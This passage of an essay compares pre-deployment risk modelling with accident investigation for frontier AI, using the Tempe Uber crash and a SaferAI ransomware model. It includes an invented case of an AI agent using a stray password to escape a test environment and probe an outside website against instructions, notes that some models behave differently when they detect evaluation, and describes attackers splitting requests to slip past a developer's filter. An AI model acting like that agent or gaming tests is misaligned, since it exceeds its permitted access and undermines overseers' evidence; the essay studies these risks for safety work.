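# Risk modelling before failure and accident analysis after it, for frontier AI

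## What are risk models and accident models?

Risk modelling and accident analysis are two ways of studying how hazardous technologies fail. Engineers build a risk model before a failure to work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Investigators analyse an accident afterwards to find out why it happened. Nuclear power and aviation have long relied on risk modelling, and the practice is now spreading to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. For instance, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

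Neither practice can replace the other. Tests before release cover the failures that testers anticipated. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that real use brings other failures, through new behaviours, attacks and uses that nobody planned for. Accident analysis can detect those failures, but only after they occur. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2004) argues that as the losses from a single accident grow, engineers have to put more effort into preventing the first accident.

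### Risk as a list of scenarios

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gave the definition of risk that much later work starts from. It first distinguishes risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of possible damage, and it exists whatever anyone does about it. Risk also includes the chance that the hazard causes actual damage, or harm. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat is very risky, but a liner reduces the risk to a small one by acting as a safeguard. For an AI system, the safeguard, or barrier, might be a filter, a monitor or a human check.

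To analyse a risk, they argue, is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers form a list in which each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. The whole list is the risk:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand lives and the certain loss of one life both multiply out to one life, but they are very different risks. To preserve this difference, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities from the worst downwards, which gives the probability of damage at least as bad as each level. Plotted on a graph, these probabilities form a curve that shows how much of the risk comes from rare disasters, which an average would hide. A Hoover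 Institution (2025) text on risk analysis still describes quantitative risk as a probability distribution over outcomes.

Touzet and colleagues apply the idea to AI and define risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. A well-formed scenario includes the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events that follow in causal order, the points where a barrier may work or fail, and the resulting harm. Estimation then assigns a likelihood and a severity to the pathway, using anything from test results to structured expert judgement. Scenarios alone are little help to someone who must trade one risk against another, but estimates made without them leave pathways out. Most of the published AI estimates they surveyed measured only what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, because it contains no estimate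 of how often harm would occur or how bad it would be.

How detailed a risk model should be depends on the decision it informs. Kaplan and Garrick argue that risk analysis always serves a decision, and that a risk can be judged acceptable only alongside the costs and benefits of that decision. If the decision is whether to give an AI model internet access, the modeller can trace the network pathways step by step and group everything else into broad categories.

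### The theory behind an investigation

An accident analysis starts from an incident and reconstructs what happened and why. An incident is an unwanted event that occurred, whether or not it did harm. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues found, however, that the OECD's definition of an AI incident requires actual harm, while the public AI Incident Database also accepts events that nearly caused it.

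The "why" depends on an accident model, a general theory of how accidents happen that investigators use to decide what to look for. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after the pilot typed the letter R into the flight computer, intending to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. The letter selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes these facts, but Leveson lists seven explanations for the wrong turn, including a pilot who did not check the new course, a computer that gave no warning, charts that disagreed with the navigation database, and the lack of an international standard for such data. Each fully accounts for the sequence of events. An investigator whose theory concerns human error will tend to cite the pilot's mistake, while one who looks at organisations and design will go on to examine the charts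 and the lack of a standard.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) complains in its *Loss Prevention Bulletin* that investigators seldom state the theory they are using, and sums up the effect as "What You Look For Is What You Find".

Leveson observes that accident models underlie hazard analysis and risk assessment before an accident as well as investigation after it. A risk modeller who thinks broken components cause accidents will list components that could break. If an investigator later uses the same accident model, they may miss the same factor that the risk modeller missed.

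### The two side by side

A risk modeller chooses which scenarios to study, and in how much detail, to suit an upcoming decision. An accident investigator has much less freedom, because the event has already happened, only the surviving records are available, and a mandate from a company, court or regulator limits the questions they can ask.

| | Risk model | Accident analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A hazard and a planned activity | One event that occurred |
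| What is already fixed | The decision that needs an answer; design and safeguards can still change | The outcome and the events that led to it |
| Evidence available | Tests, expert judgement, records of similar systems | Logs, system documentation, interviews, records of who approved what |
| Who chooses the boundary | The modeller, to suit the decision | Whoever grants the mandate, then the investigator who decides where to stop |
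| Typical error | Leaving out the scenario that later occurs | Stopping at the nearest cause, or at someone to blame |

An invented example shows the difference. A company wants to know how well a new AI agent, a model that carries out many steps using tools such as a command line, can find security flaws. It puts a practice server inside a closed test environment and tells the agent to report any flaw in that server and touch nothing else. The environment has one intended opening, a service from which the agent can download software.

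Before the test, a risk modeller writes down what could go wrong. The agent might wreck the practice server, which would lose a day's work; the modeller puts this at one chance in twenty. It might also get out through the download service and break into a stranger's computer. That would require four things to happen in a row: the service has a configuration error (2%), the agent finds the error (30% if there is one), the agent exploits it against instructions (10% if it has found it), and the monitor fails to stop the attempt (50%). Multiplying these gives 0.0003, or three tests in ten thousand. The company can now compare its options. Removing the download service would close this route but make the test less realistic, while having a person watch live would lower the chance that an attempt goes unstopped. The modeller doesn't try to work out which flaw the agent might find in the practice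 server, because the answer wouldn't change any decision.

The company keeps the download service, checks its configuration and runs the test. The agent finds a stray password and uses it to log in to the machine that collects the test results. That machine has internet access, so the agent starts probing a stranger's website from there. The website's owner complains, but nothing breaks.

The figure of three in ten thousand is no use to the investigator, because the event has already happened, and by a different route. The investigator now needs evidence. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list the main kinds as activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. Sidhu and colleagues would add the organisational record, such as design changes, oversight arrangements and approvals. The investigator may learn from the logs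 when the agent found the password and what it did next, and from the approvals that two teams each assumed the other had secured the results machine. An investigator who thinks in chains of events could stop at the password, while one who looks at the organisation would go on to the two teams. If the mandate covers only network security, the report may never address why the agent went beyond its instructions.

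Even a thorough investigation of this run would not show how often such an agent would do the same thing. To estimate that, someone has to add the route through the results machine to the list of scenarios and assign it a probability.

### Variability and lack of knowledge

Such an estimate involves two kinds of uncertainty: variability and lack of knowledge. Suppose the company repeats the test a thousand times under identical conditions, and the agent leaves the environment in twelve runs. The outcome varies from one run to the next, and more runs will measure this variability more precisely but not reduce it. Before the first run, the company also did not know whether the rate was nearer one in a hundred or one in ten, and evidence from the runs reduces that lack of knowledge.

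Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief. A person can give a single number for the chance that the next coin toss will come up heads, but if asked what share of 10,000 tosses will be heads, they should give a range of possible shares and how strongly they believe in each. In Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition of risk, a curve, pᵢ(φᵢ), replaces the single probability *pᵢ* in each line of the list. The curve shows how belief is distributed over the possible frequencies φᵢ of that scenario.

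A person's judgement of risk depends on what that person knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching into it was perfectly safe, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

Touzet and colleagues judge that most of the uncertainty about advanced AI comes from lack of knowledge. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often cannot examine the models. Even developers have no complete blueprint, because training fits billions or trillions of numerical values to data instead of assembling parts that people designed. Running one test a thousand times can show how often an outcome occurs in that test, but not whether it would occur as often with other tools, other users or a different network.

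### Why the uncertainty about frontier AI is unbounded

These two kinds of uncertainty concern scenarios that somebody has already written down. Unbounded uncertainty remains because nobody can list every possible use, behaviour and failure path. In the invented case, the list omitted the results machine, so refining the four percentages would not have helped.

Critics raised the same problem about a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor accidents. They objected that the number of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the danger lies in the scenarios the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is incomplete but denied that this counted against building reactors, since the lists for the alternatives to reactors are incomplete too. They also proposed adding a category called "other" for every scenario not yet thought of. Analysts estimate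 its probability as they do for the other categories, using the evidence that no such scenario has occurred in all the years of operation so far.

This answer works well when the record is long and the machines are similar, but less well for a technology with a short record and frequent design changes. The argument about alternatives is also limited, because every option has an "other" category but these categories can differ in size. For example, a company takes on more unlisted scenarios by releasing a model to millions of people than by keeping it in a laboratory.

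General-purpose use is one of several features of frontier AI that make the category large and hard to estimate. Traditional safety work begins by defining a system's purpose and boundaries, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain why both are hard to define for frontier AI. What a model can do depends on its prompts, tools and surrounding software, and other companies adapt the same model for use in many sectors. Ziosi and colleagues think this makes it harder to apply methods that engineers developed for bounded, deterministic systems.

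Developers also discover some abilities only after training. New capabilities are unpredictable, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, and testing does not fully show what a finished model can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may underestimate a model by giving it less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will.

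New versions then follow quickly, which weakens the record that the "other" category relies on. A year without accidents is good evidence about next year only if next year's model and the setting it runs in are much the same. Collections of past AI incidents do not fill the gap. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many of them rely on voluntary reports, which favour the events that drew the most public attention over the most probable or most severe ones.

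Finally, people and models can adapt to safeguards. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a system that detects phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information such as passwords. An analyst who treats each attack as an independent trial will underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from earlier failures. Some models can also distinguish an evaluation from real use and act differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for that report. Good behaviour during a test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour after release, even if testers repeat the test many times.

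Developers have two main tools for deciding whether to train or release a model. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, chosen in advance, at which a developer has committed to add stronger safeguards or stop. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

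## What can an accident investigation establish, and where does it stop?

Capability thresholds and safety cases both depend on some idea of how a system could fail, and in older industries much of that knowledge came from investigating accidents. Investigators can often establish in great detail what happened, but their explanation of why it happened depends on their accident model and how far back they trace the causes.

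### Four accident models

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company in the first half of the twentieth century, compared an industrial accident to a row of five falling dominoes. A person's background comes first, then a personal fault such as recklessness, then an unsafe act or a physical hazard, then the accident, and finally the injury. Removing any of the first three dominoes prevents the injury, and Heinrich thought the unsafe act or hazard was the best one to remove. Investigators who use this model work backwards from the injury along a single line of events and often arrive at something a worker did. The model works well for a hand caught in a machine, but less well when several things go wrong in parallel and none causes the next.

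The British psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice is a barrier with holes in it. Some holes are mistakes by the people operating the system, and others come from decisions managers made long before about design, staffing or training. Harm occurs when the holes line up. An investigator using this model asks why each barrier failed and who left the hole in it. The model also shows why it is risky to multiply the barriers' failure rates as if they were independent, because one budget cut can open holes in all of them.

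In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly that trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds a part that can interact with the rest. Investigators who follow Perrow therefore examine the structure of the system more than the conduct of its operators. The theory's weakness is that complexity and coupling are hard to measure, so an investigator can describe almost any system as complex once it has failed.

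Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller can be a person, a program, a manager or a regulator. Each one acts on the level below, receives feedback from it, and has a model of its state. Accidents happen when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because a controller's model is wrong. No component has to fail, since software can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause an accident. The investigator maps the controllers from the operator up to the legislature, then asks what each was supposed to prevent and what feedback it received. STPA, Leveson's method for analysing hazards in advance, is based on the same theory.

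IChemE argues that linear models, in which one thing simply causes another, are no longer adequate for modern process plants. But a wider model takes more work to apply, and the investigator still has to decide which controllers to include.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the driver's seat was an Uber employee whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated for twenty months and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

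The investigators began with unusually good evidence about the software, because the car had recorded what its sensors detected and how the software responded.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle and predicts that she will not enter the car's path |
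| 1.5 | The classification returns to "other"; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The classification returns to "bicycle", now directly in the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision, not if it would only reduce the impact.

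The car's records showed no sensor or system failure, so an investigator looking for a broken part would have found nothing. The broadcaster KPBS (2019) focused mainly on the software when it covered the investigators' early findings, twelve days before the board met to decide on a cause. Its article opened with the car's failure to recognise a jaywalking pedestrian and the limits of its braking system.

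Uber's design relied on the driver to brake in this situation, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone.

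The operator's inattention also had causes. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse at noticing its failures as the failures become rarer. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. She deliberately broke Uber's rules by watching television, and the investigators treated this as both a violation and a typical effect of the job she had been given.

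Uber had designed that job. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to put more test cars on the road. It had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. It had no safety division. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulated sensors worked perfectly.

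At this level, the investigation resembles one based on Reason's model. The NTSB describes the second operator and the Volvo's automatic braking as layers of safety redundancy that Uber removed, and it attributes the company's failures to an inadequate safety culture.

Finally, the inquiry examined the regulators. Arizona let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission as long as someone was inside. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Only 16 companies had submitted one by the time of the report, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

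The formal statement of probable cause names the operator first, then lists Uber's failures, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Of the six recommendations, two went to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle officials and one to Uber, and none to test-car operators. This difference in focus is reasonable, because the event that best explains one crash may not be the best thing to change to prevent the next. But anyone who reads only the probable cause will miss most of what the investigators thought should be done.

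### Stop rules and search rules

Every cause has earlier causes, so investigators have to end the search on some basis other than the facts. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argues that the causes people identify after an accident depend on a pragmatic "stop rule" for ending the analysis.

An investigation may stop because the evidence runs out. The Tempe investigators could not determine how Herzberg had reached the middle of the road, or whether she failed to see the car or expected it to brake. Sometimes an investigation stops at an explanation so familiar that nobody asks for another. The Tempe inquiry could easily have stopped at "the driver was on her phone". An inquiry may also stop at something its audience can change. The NTSB makes recommendations to companies and public bodies, and its inquiry ended with them. It recorded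 that using one operator per car let Uber run more cars, but did not examine why the company wanted to expand so quickly or why Arizona had chosen such light rules. A different body, such as a legislative committee, might have started with those questions.

The accident model an investigator chooses also limits which causes they look for. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) compared eight accident investigation manuals on their assumptions about how accidents happen, the factors they cover and the steps they prescribe. All eight manuals used what the paper calls complex linear models, in which several causes may combine but still lead in one direction towards the accident. The factors were generally people, technology, organisation and information. The causes that investigators found reflected these assumptions, and typically became the list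 of specific problems to fix.

A factor that a manual omits may go uninvestigated and uncorrected. However, the comparison covered only manuals, and experienced investigators may depart from them. A manual can also broaden an investigation. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) describes a method, used in the Swedish nuclear industry since the 1990s, that gives equal attention to human, technical and organisational factors. This would discourage investigators from stopping at the operator, but it would not necessarily lead them to examine a regulator outside the organisation.

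### Hindsight

Investigators also know the outcome, and this affects their judgement of what people should have foreseen. The classic evidence comes from three experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. The online reference entry *Hindsight bias* describes one version, in which five groups of students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. There were four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Four of the groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred, so at least three were told something false. The fifth group was not told the outcome. All the students then gave the probability that they would have assigned to each outcome in advance.

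In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper, Fischhoff (2003) reports that people who were told an outcome judged it more probable, whether or not they had been told the truth and whether or not the outcome was likely. They also changed their minds about which facts in the story were relevant, and most did not notice that the outcome had influenced them. In the later experiments, people overestimated how much they would have known without being told the answer, and how much others had known.

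FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat this work, two of which failed. The successful attempt, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants. Hindsight bias is therefore a good reason to check a judgement against other evidence, but the experiments do not provide a correction that an investigator could apply to it.

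Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the Tempe report that the crash was "predictable and avoidable" and that only its exact time and place were unpredictable. The evidence supports him, because Uber already knew about both of the hazards involved, jaywalking pedestrians and operators using their phones. Its operator training covered jaywalkers, and operators said they met them routinely. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, even though it seldom checked.

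The accident record, however, gave little warning. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of these, and none was a collision with a pedestrian. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years. A risk modeller in early 2018 had good reason to include a distracted operator and a jaywalker in the list of scenarios, but could easily have left them out by relying only on past crashes.

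Knowing the outcome also affects what people call an error, as Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) discuss in *Behind Human Error*. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of road, the Tempe operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Nobody was crossing in front of the car, so nothing happened and nobody reported it. Her last look down before the collision lasted about five seconds. An investigator who judges her conduct by its consequences will treat the shorter look as much worse, although the longer one left more time for something to go wrong.

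### What an independent board adds

A well-designed investigation board can reduce some of these limits. The US Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), established in 1967, to investigate transport accidents, determine their probable causes and recommend improvements. The board does not decide who is at fault or legally liable, and the law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages. This gives companies less reason to treat the investigation as a trial. The board can also compel people to give evidence.

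The organisations involved take part in the investigation as "parties", which in this case were Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department. Uber had an obvious conflict of interest because it supplied most of the data about its own software. But investigators could check some of that data, and they found that Uber's records of the car's motion matched those from Volvo's equipment. The board also had its own specialists on the road, the vehicle, the company's operations, human performance and the recorders, which made the investigation less likely to favour one profession's explanation.

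Board members then vote on the report and can attach their own statements. The recommendations are not binding. The NTSB sent its recommendations to NHTSA in December 2019 and asked for a response within 90 days (NTSB, 2019), and NHTSA replied in March 2020 (NHTSA, 2020).

The effects of the Tempe investigation varied with who had to act. Investigators told Uber about safety problems as they found them, and the company also commissioned an outside review. By December 2018, Uber had put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that warn an inattentive operator, and changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced their July 2018 testing guidance. Arizona had not changed its requirements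 by November 2019. Federal regulators can be slower still. The NTSB has recommended collision-avoidance technology since 1995, but in 2019 NHTSA still had no mandatory standard for automatic emergency braking.

The investigation also showed how separate decisions had combined. Uber suppressed braking to avoid false alarms, switched off Volvo's brakes to avoid interference, and removed the second operator because a new tablet had simplified the work. Each decision had a plausible reason, but together they left one person as the last barrier, doing a job that people are known to do badly. Although a risk modeller could have listed each decision, this combination would have been hard to find in advance because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly.

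### From one accident to many

A single accident is enough to prove that something can happen. In the Tempe accident, a trained operator did not intervene in time, so no developer could reasonably claim afterwards that trained operators always will.

Investigators can extend a finding to other systems that share the relevant feature. All of Uber's 2017 Volvo test cars ran the same software, so all of them would have discarded an object's history. Another company's cars might not, and someone would have to check. Automation complacency is easier to generalise because researchers and investigators have found it beyond the Tempe crash, in air traffic control, aviation, simulated industrial monitoring and the grounding of a passenger ship. The same limit applies to the AI agent incidents of 2026, since a flaw in one company's test environment need not exist in another's.

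A frequency estimated from a single accident is very uncertain. If each of the 50,000 trips on the Tempe route carried the same small risk of a death, the one observed death gives a 95% confidence interval for that risk of about 1 in 2 million trips to about 1 in 9,000. The real uncertainty is larger, because Uber changed its staffing during the period. The estimate is also likely to be too high, because this route was chosen for the calculation only because someone died there.

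Counting causes across many accident reports does not solve the problem. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB linked the large majority of the 36,560 American road deaths in 2018 to human error. That does not mean automation could prevent the same share of deaths. The Tempe crash, for example, would count as human error based on its probable cause, even though software was driving the car.

A fix that would have prevented one accident also needs testing under other conditions. When Uber simulated the crash with its revised software, the simulated car started to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The revised software no longer suppressed emergency braking, and Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then the company was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from a limit of 45 at the time of the crash.

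## How is a risk model built before anything has gone wrong?

A risk modeller chooses an accident that hasn't happened and works out how it could, whereas the Tempe investigators started from a death and worked back to its causes. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has modelled a ransomware attack and published its method and results. In this scenario, a criminal group uses an AI model to help it break into a small company's network, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals so that nobody can read them, and demands payment.

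### Choosing the harm and the scenario

The modeller first decides which harm to measure. Ransomware costs money, but it can also cause distress or, in a hospital, kill people. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, measured only economic damage, in dollars per year. This gave all their scenarios a common unit, but a death would count only for its economic cost.

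"AI-assisted cyberattack" still covers far too many events to model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides them by attacker, target and type of attack, and its example lists produce 560 combinations. SaferAI kept the combinations that were realistic, had often happened before and could be helped by AI, then removed near-duplicates. Nine scenarios remained, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. In the ransomware scenario, a group in the middle of a five-level scale of attackers exploits a flaw in a small company's internet-facing software.

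Choosing scenarios partly by their history favours familiar attacks. The method paper accepts this bias because it covers only the next twelve months, when new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system instead, listing its abilities, its knowledge and the things it has access to. The assessor then imagines one of these at its highest plausible level, holds the others fixed, and asks what new harm becomes possible. This method is more likely to find an unfamiliar scenario, but it covers so much that each scenario gets less attention. Wisakanto and colleagues accept "a mediocre answer to the right question" in return for broader coverage.

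### Tracing causes and consequences

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a ransomware group makes a company permanently lose its files. The group must get into the network, the encrypting software must run, and the backups must fail. All three are necessary, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate. The group could get in through a flaw in the website or with a stolen password. Either is enough, so the analyst joins these two with an OR gate. The analyst keeps splitting each item until someone can estimate its probability.

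The gates also determine how the analyst combines probabilities. At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. At an OR gate, the analyst calculates the chance that every route fails and subtracts it from one. If the website route works 10% of the time and the password route 20%, and the two are independent, the group's chance of getting in is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28.

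The tree also shows the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the loss, called minimal cut sets. This tree has two, one for each way in, and both include the failure of the backups. Better backups would therefore help against both, while fixing the website would help against only one.

Fault trees are less useful for analysing the AI model itself. Engineers can combine the failure rates of a power network's transformers and circuit breakers, but as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, a modern neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts like these. The ransomware model represents AI's effect as a change in the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success or the damage each successful attack does.

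An event tree runs in the other direction, from an initial event to its possible outcomes. In a hypothetical set of 100 break-ins, staff notice 60 before any encryption starts, and each clean-up costs $10,000. In another 30, the attack goes ahead but the backups work, and each company loses $100,000 in interrupted business. The last 10 companies lose their files, which costs them $500,000 each. The average loss is $86,000, although no company loses that amount, and the ten worst cases account for more than half of the total.

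Touzet and colleagues explain that analysts often combine event trees with fault trees. The event tree branches on whether the backups work, and analysts use a fault tree to calculate the probability that they fail.

How finely to split the steps is a matter of judgement. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of an AI model. But once a step such as "the group gets in" is split, experts can no longer allow for routes that nobody has written down. They may also picture different methods for each small step, so that their combined answers describe an attack that could not really happen. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues avoid splitting a step when good data exist for the whole of it. They draw their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' activities into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving between machines.

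### Control loops and barriers

Fault and event trees mainly record failures, so they tend to miss accidents like the Tempe crash, in which the car's sensors and software worked as designed. Leveson designed STPA to find such cases. The analyst draws each controller, what it controls and what feedback it receives. For every control action, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe: the controller doesn't take it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or not long enough.

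In the ransomware scenario, suppose the AI developer has an automatic filter that blocks dangerous requests and a policy team that can close accounts. The group divides its attack into small requests that each look like routine network maintenance, so the filter allows them all, as its rules require. The policy team receives reports only about blocked requests, so it believes the account is harmless and leaves it open. The team lacks the feedback it needs, even though no component has broken. Reports on each account's overall activity might solve the problem. Touzet and colleagues give a similar example, in which a filter passes a disguised request for a biological laboratory protocol while the human override is delayed.

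STPA doesn't supply probabilities, so the modeller adds its scenarios to the trees and estimates there how likely they are. The modeller then marks the barriers on a bow-tie diagram, which places a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. If the event is the break-in, the barriers on the left include the developer's filter and the company's software updates, and those on the right include intrusion detection and backups.

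The diagram makes gaps easy to see. An attacker with a stolen password could get in even if the company's software is up to date. A company with excellent backups could still face a ransom demand, because the attacker can threaten to publish copied data.

### Getting numbers without accident data

SaferAI combines four quantities for each scenario:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

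Suppose 100 hacking groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in damage. The annual damage is $20 million. If AI raises both the number of attempts and the success rate by half, the damage rises to $45 million, because the two increases multiply. A test of hacking skill alone would not reveal the effect of the extra attempts.

The modellers first estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. They can use police and government reports, security companies' data and past cases, but these records are incomplete because attackers seldom publish their failures and victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations.

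No comparable record exists for attacks that use a more capable AI model, so the modellers turn to expert elicitation. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see one another's answers and then revise their own. SaferAI used a variant called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. They don't have to agree, because the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

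In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate a single step in a risk model, the chance that a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large company could create and deploy working malware. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The experts saw five puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success if this were the hardest puzzle its AI model could reliably solve. They also received a starting figure of 25% for a group without AI.

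Seven experts completed the two-hour workshop, but the organisers excluded two who had misread the question. The other five estimated that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They estimated that a model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

That range was wide largely because two discussion groups reached different estimates. The table shows the final estimates that three experts in group A and two in group B gave for the first four puzzles.

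| Fastest human team's time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so an AI model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied that puzzles are tidy and isolated, whereas real malware involves many connected problems at once. Testing models on more puzzles would not settle this disagreement. The pilot study recommends experiments that compare how well people perform a realistic task with and without AI.

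Two experts in group A also gave lower estimates for the 123-minute puzzle than for the 42-minute one. One explained that the longer puzzle was more tedious and needed less creativity. Solving time is therefore an imperfect measure of difficulty, and an error in ranking the puzzles would affect the risk estimate.

### Simulating over ranges

An expert's answer is a range, and multiplying the best guesses would throw most of it away. It would also give the wrong average. Suppose an expert thinks attackers will make 10 attempts a year, but the number could be anywhere from 5 to 45. SaferAI represents such a quantity with a curve whose average is:

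average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Here that comes to 15, half as much again as the best guess, because the range stretches much further upwards than downwards.

Monte Carlo simulation keeps the whole range of possible values for each quantity. A computer draws a value for each quantity from its curve, calculates the annual damage, and repeats this many times. The results show how often the damage exceeds any given amount. In each run, SaferAI takes every value from the same expert, so if an expert expects both more attacks and more damage from each, those estimates stay together.

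The resulting spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about average annual damage, not year-to-year variation in damage. It also captures rare disasters poorly, because people find it hard to allow for extreme losses when they estimate an average. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues therefore expect their totals to be too low where a few enormous losses dominate, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

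### When barriers share a cause

Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a shorter calculation, which the SaferAI method paper quotes:

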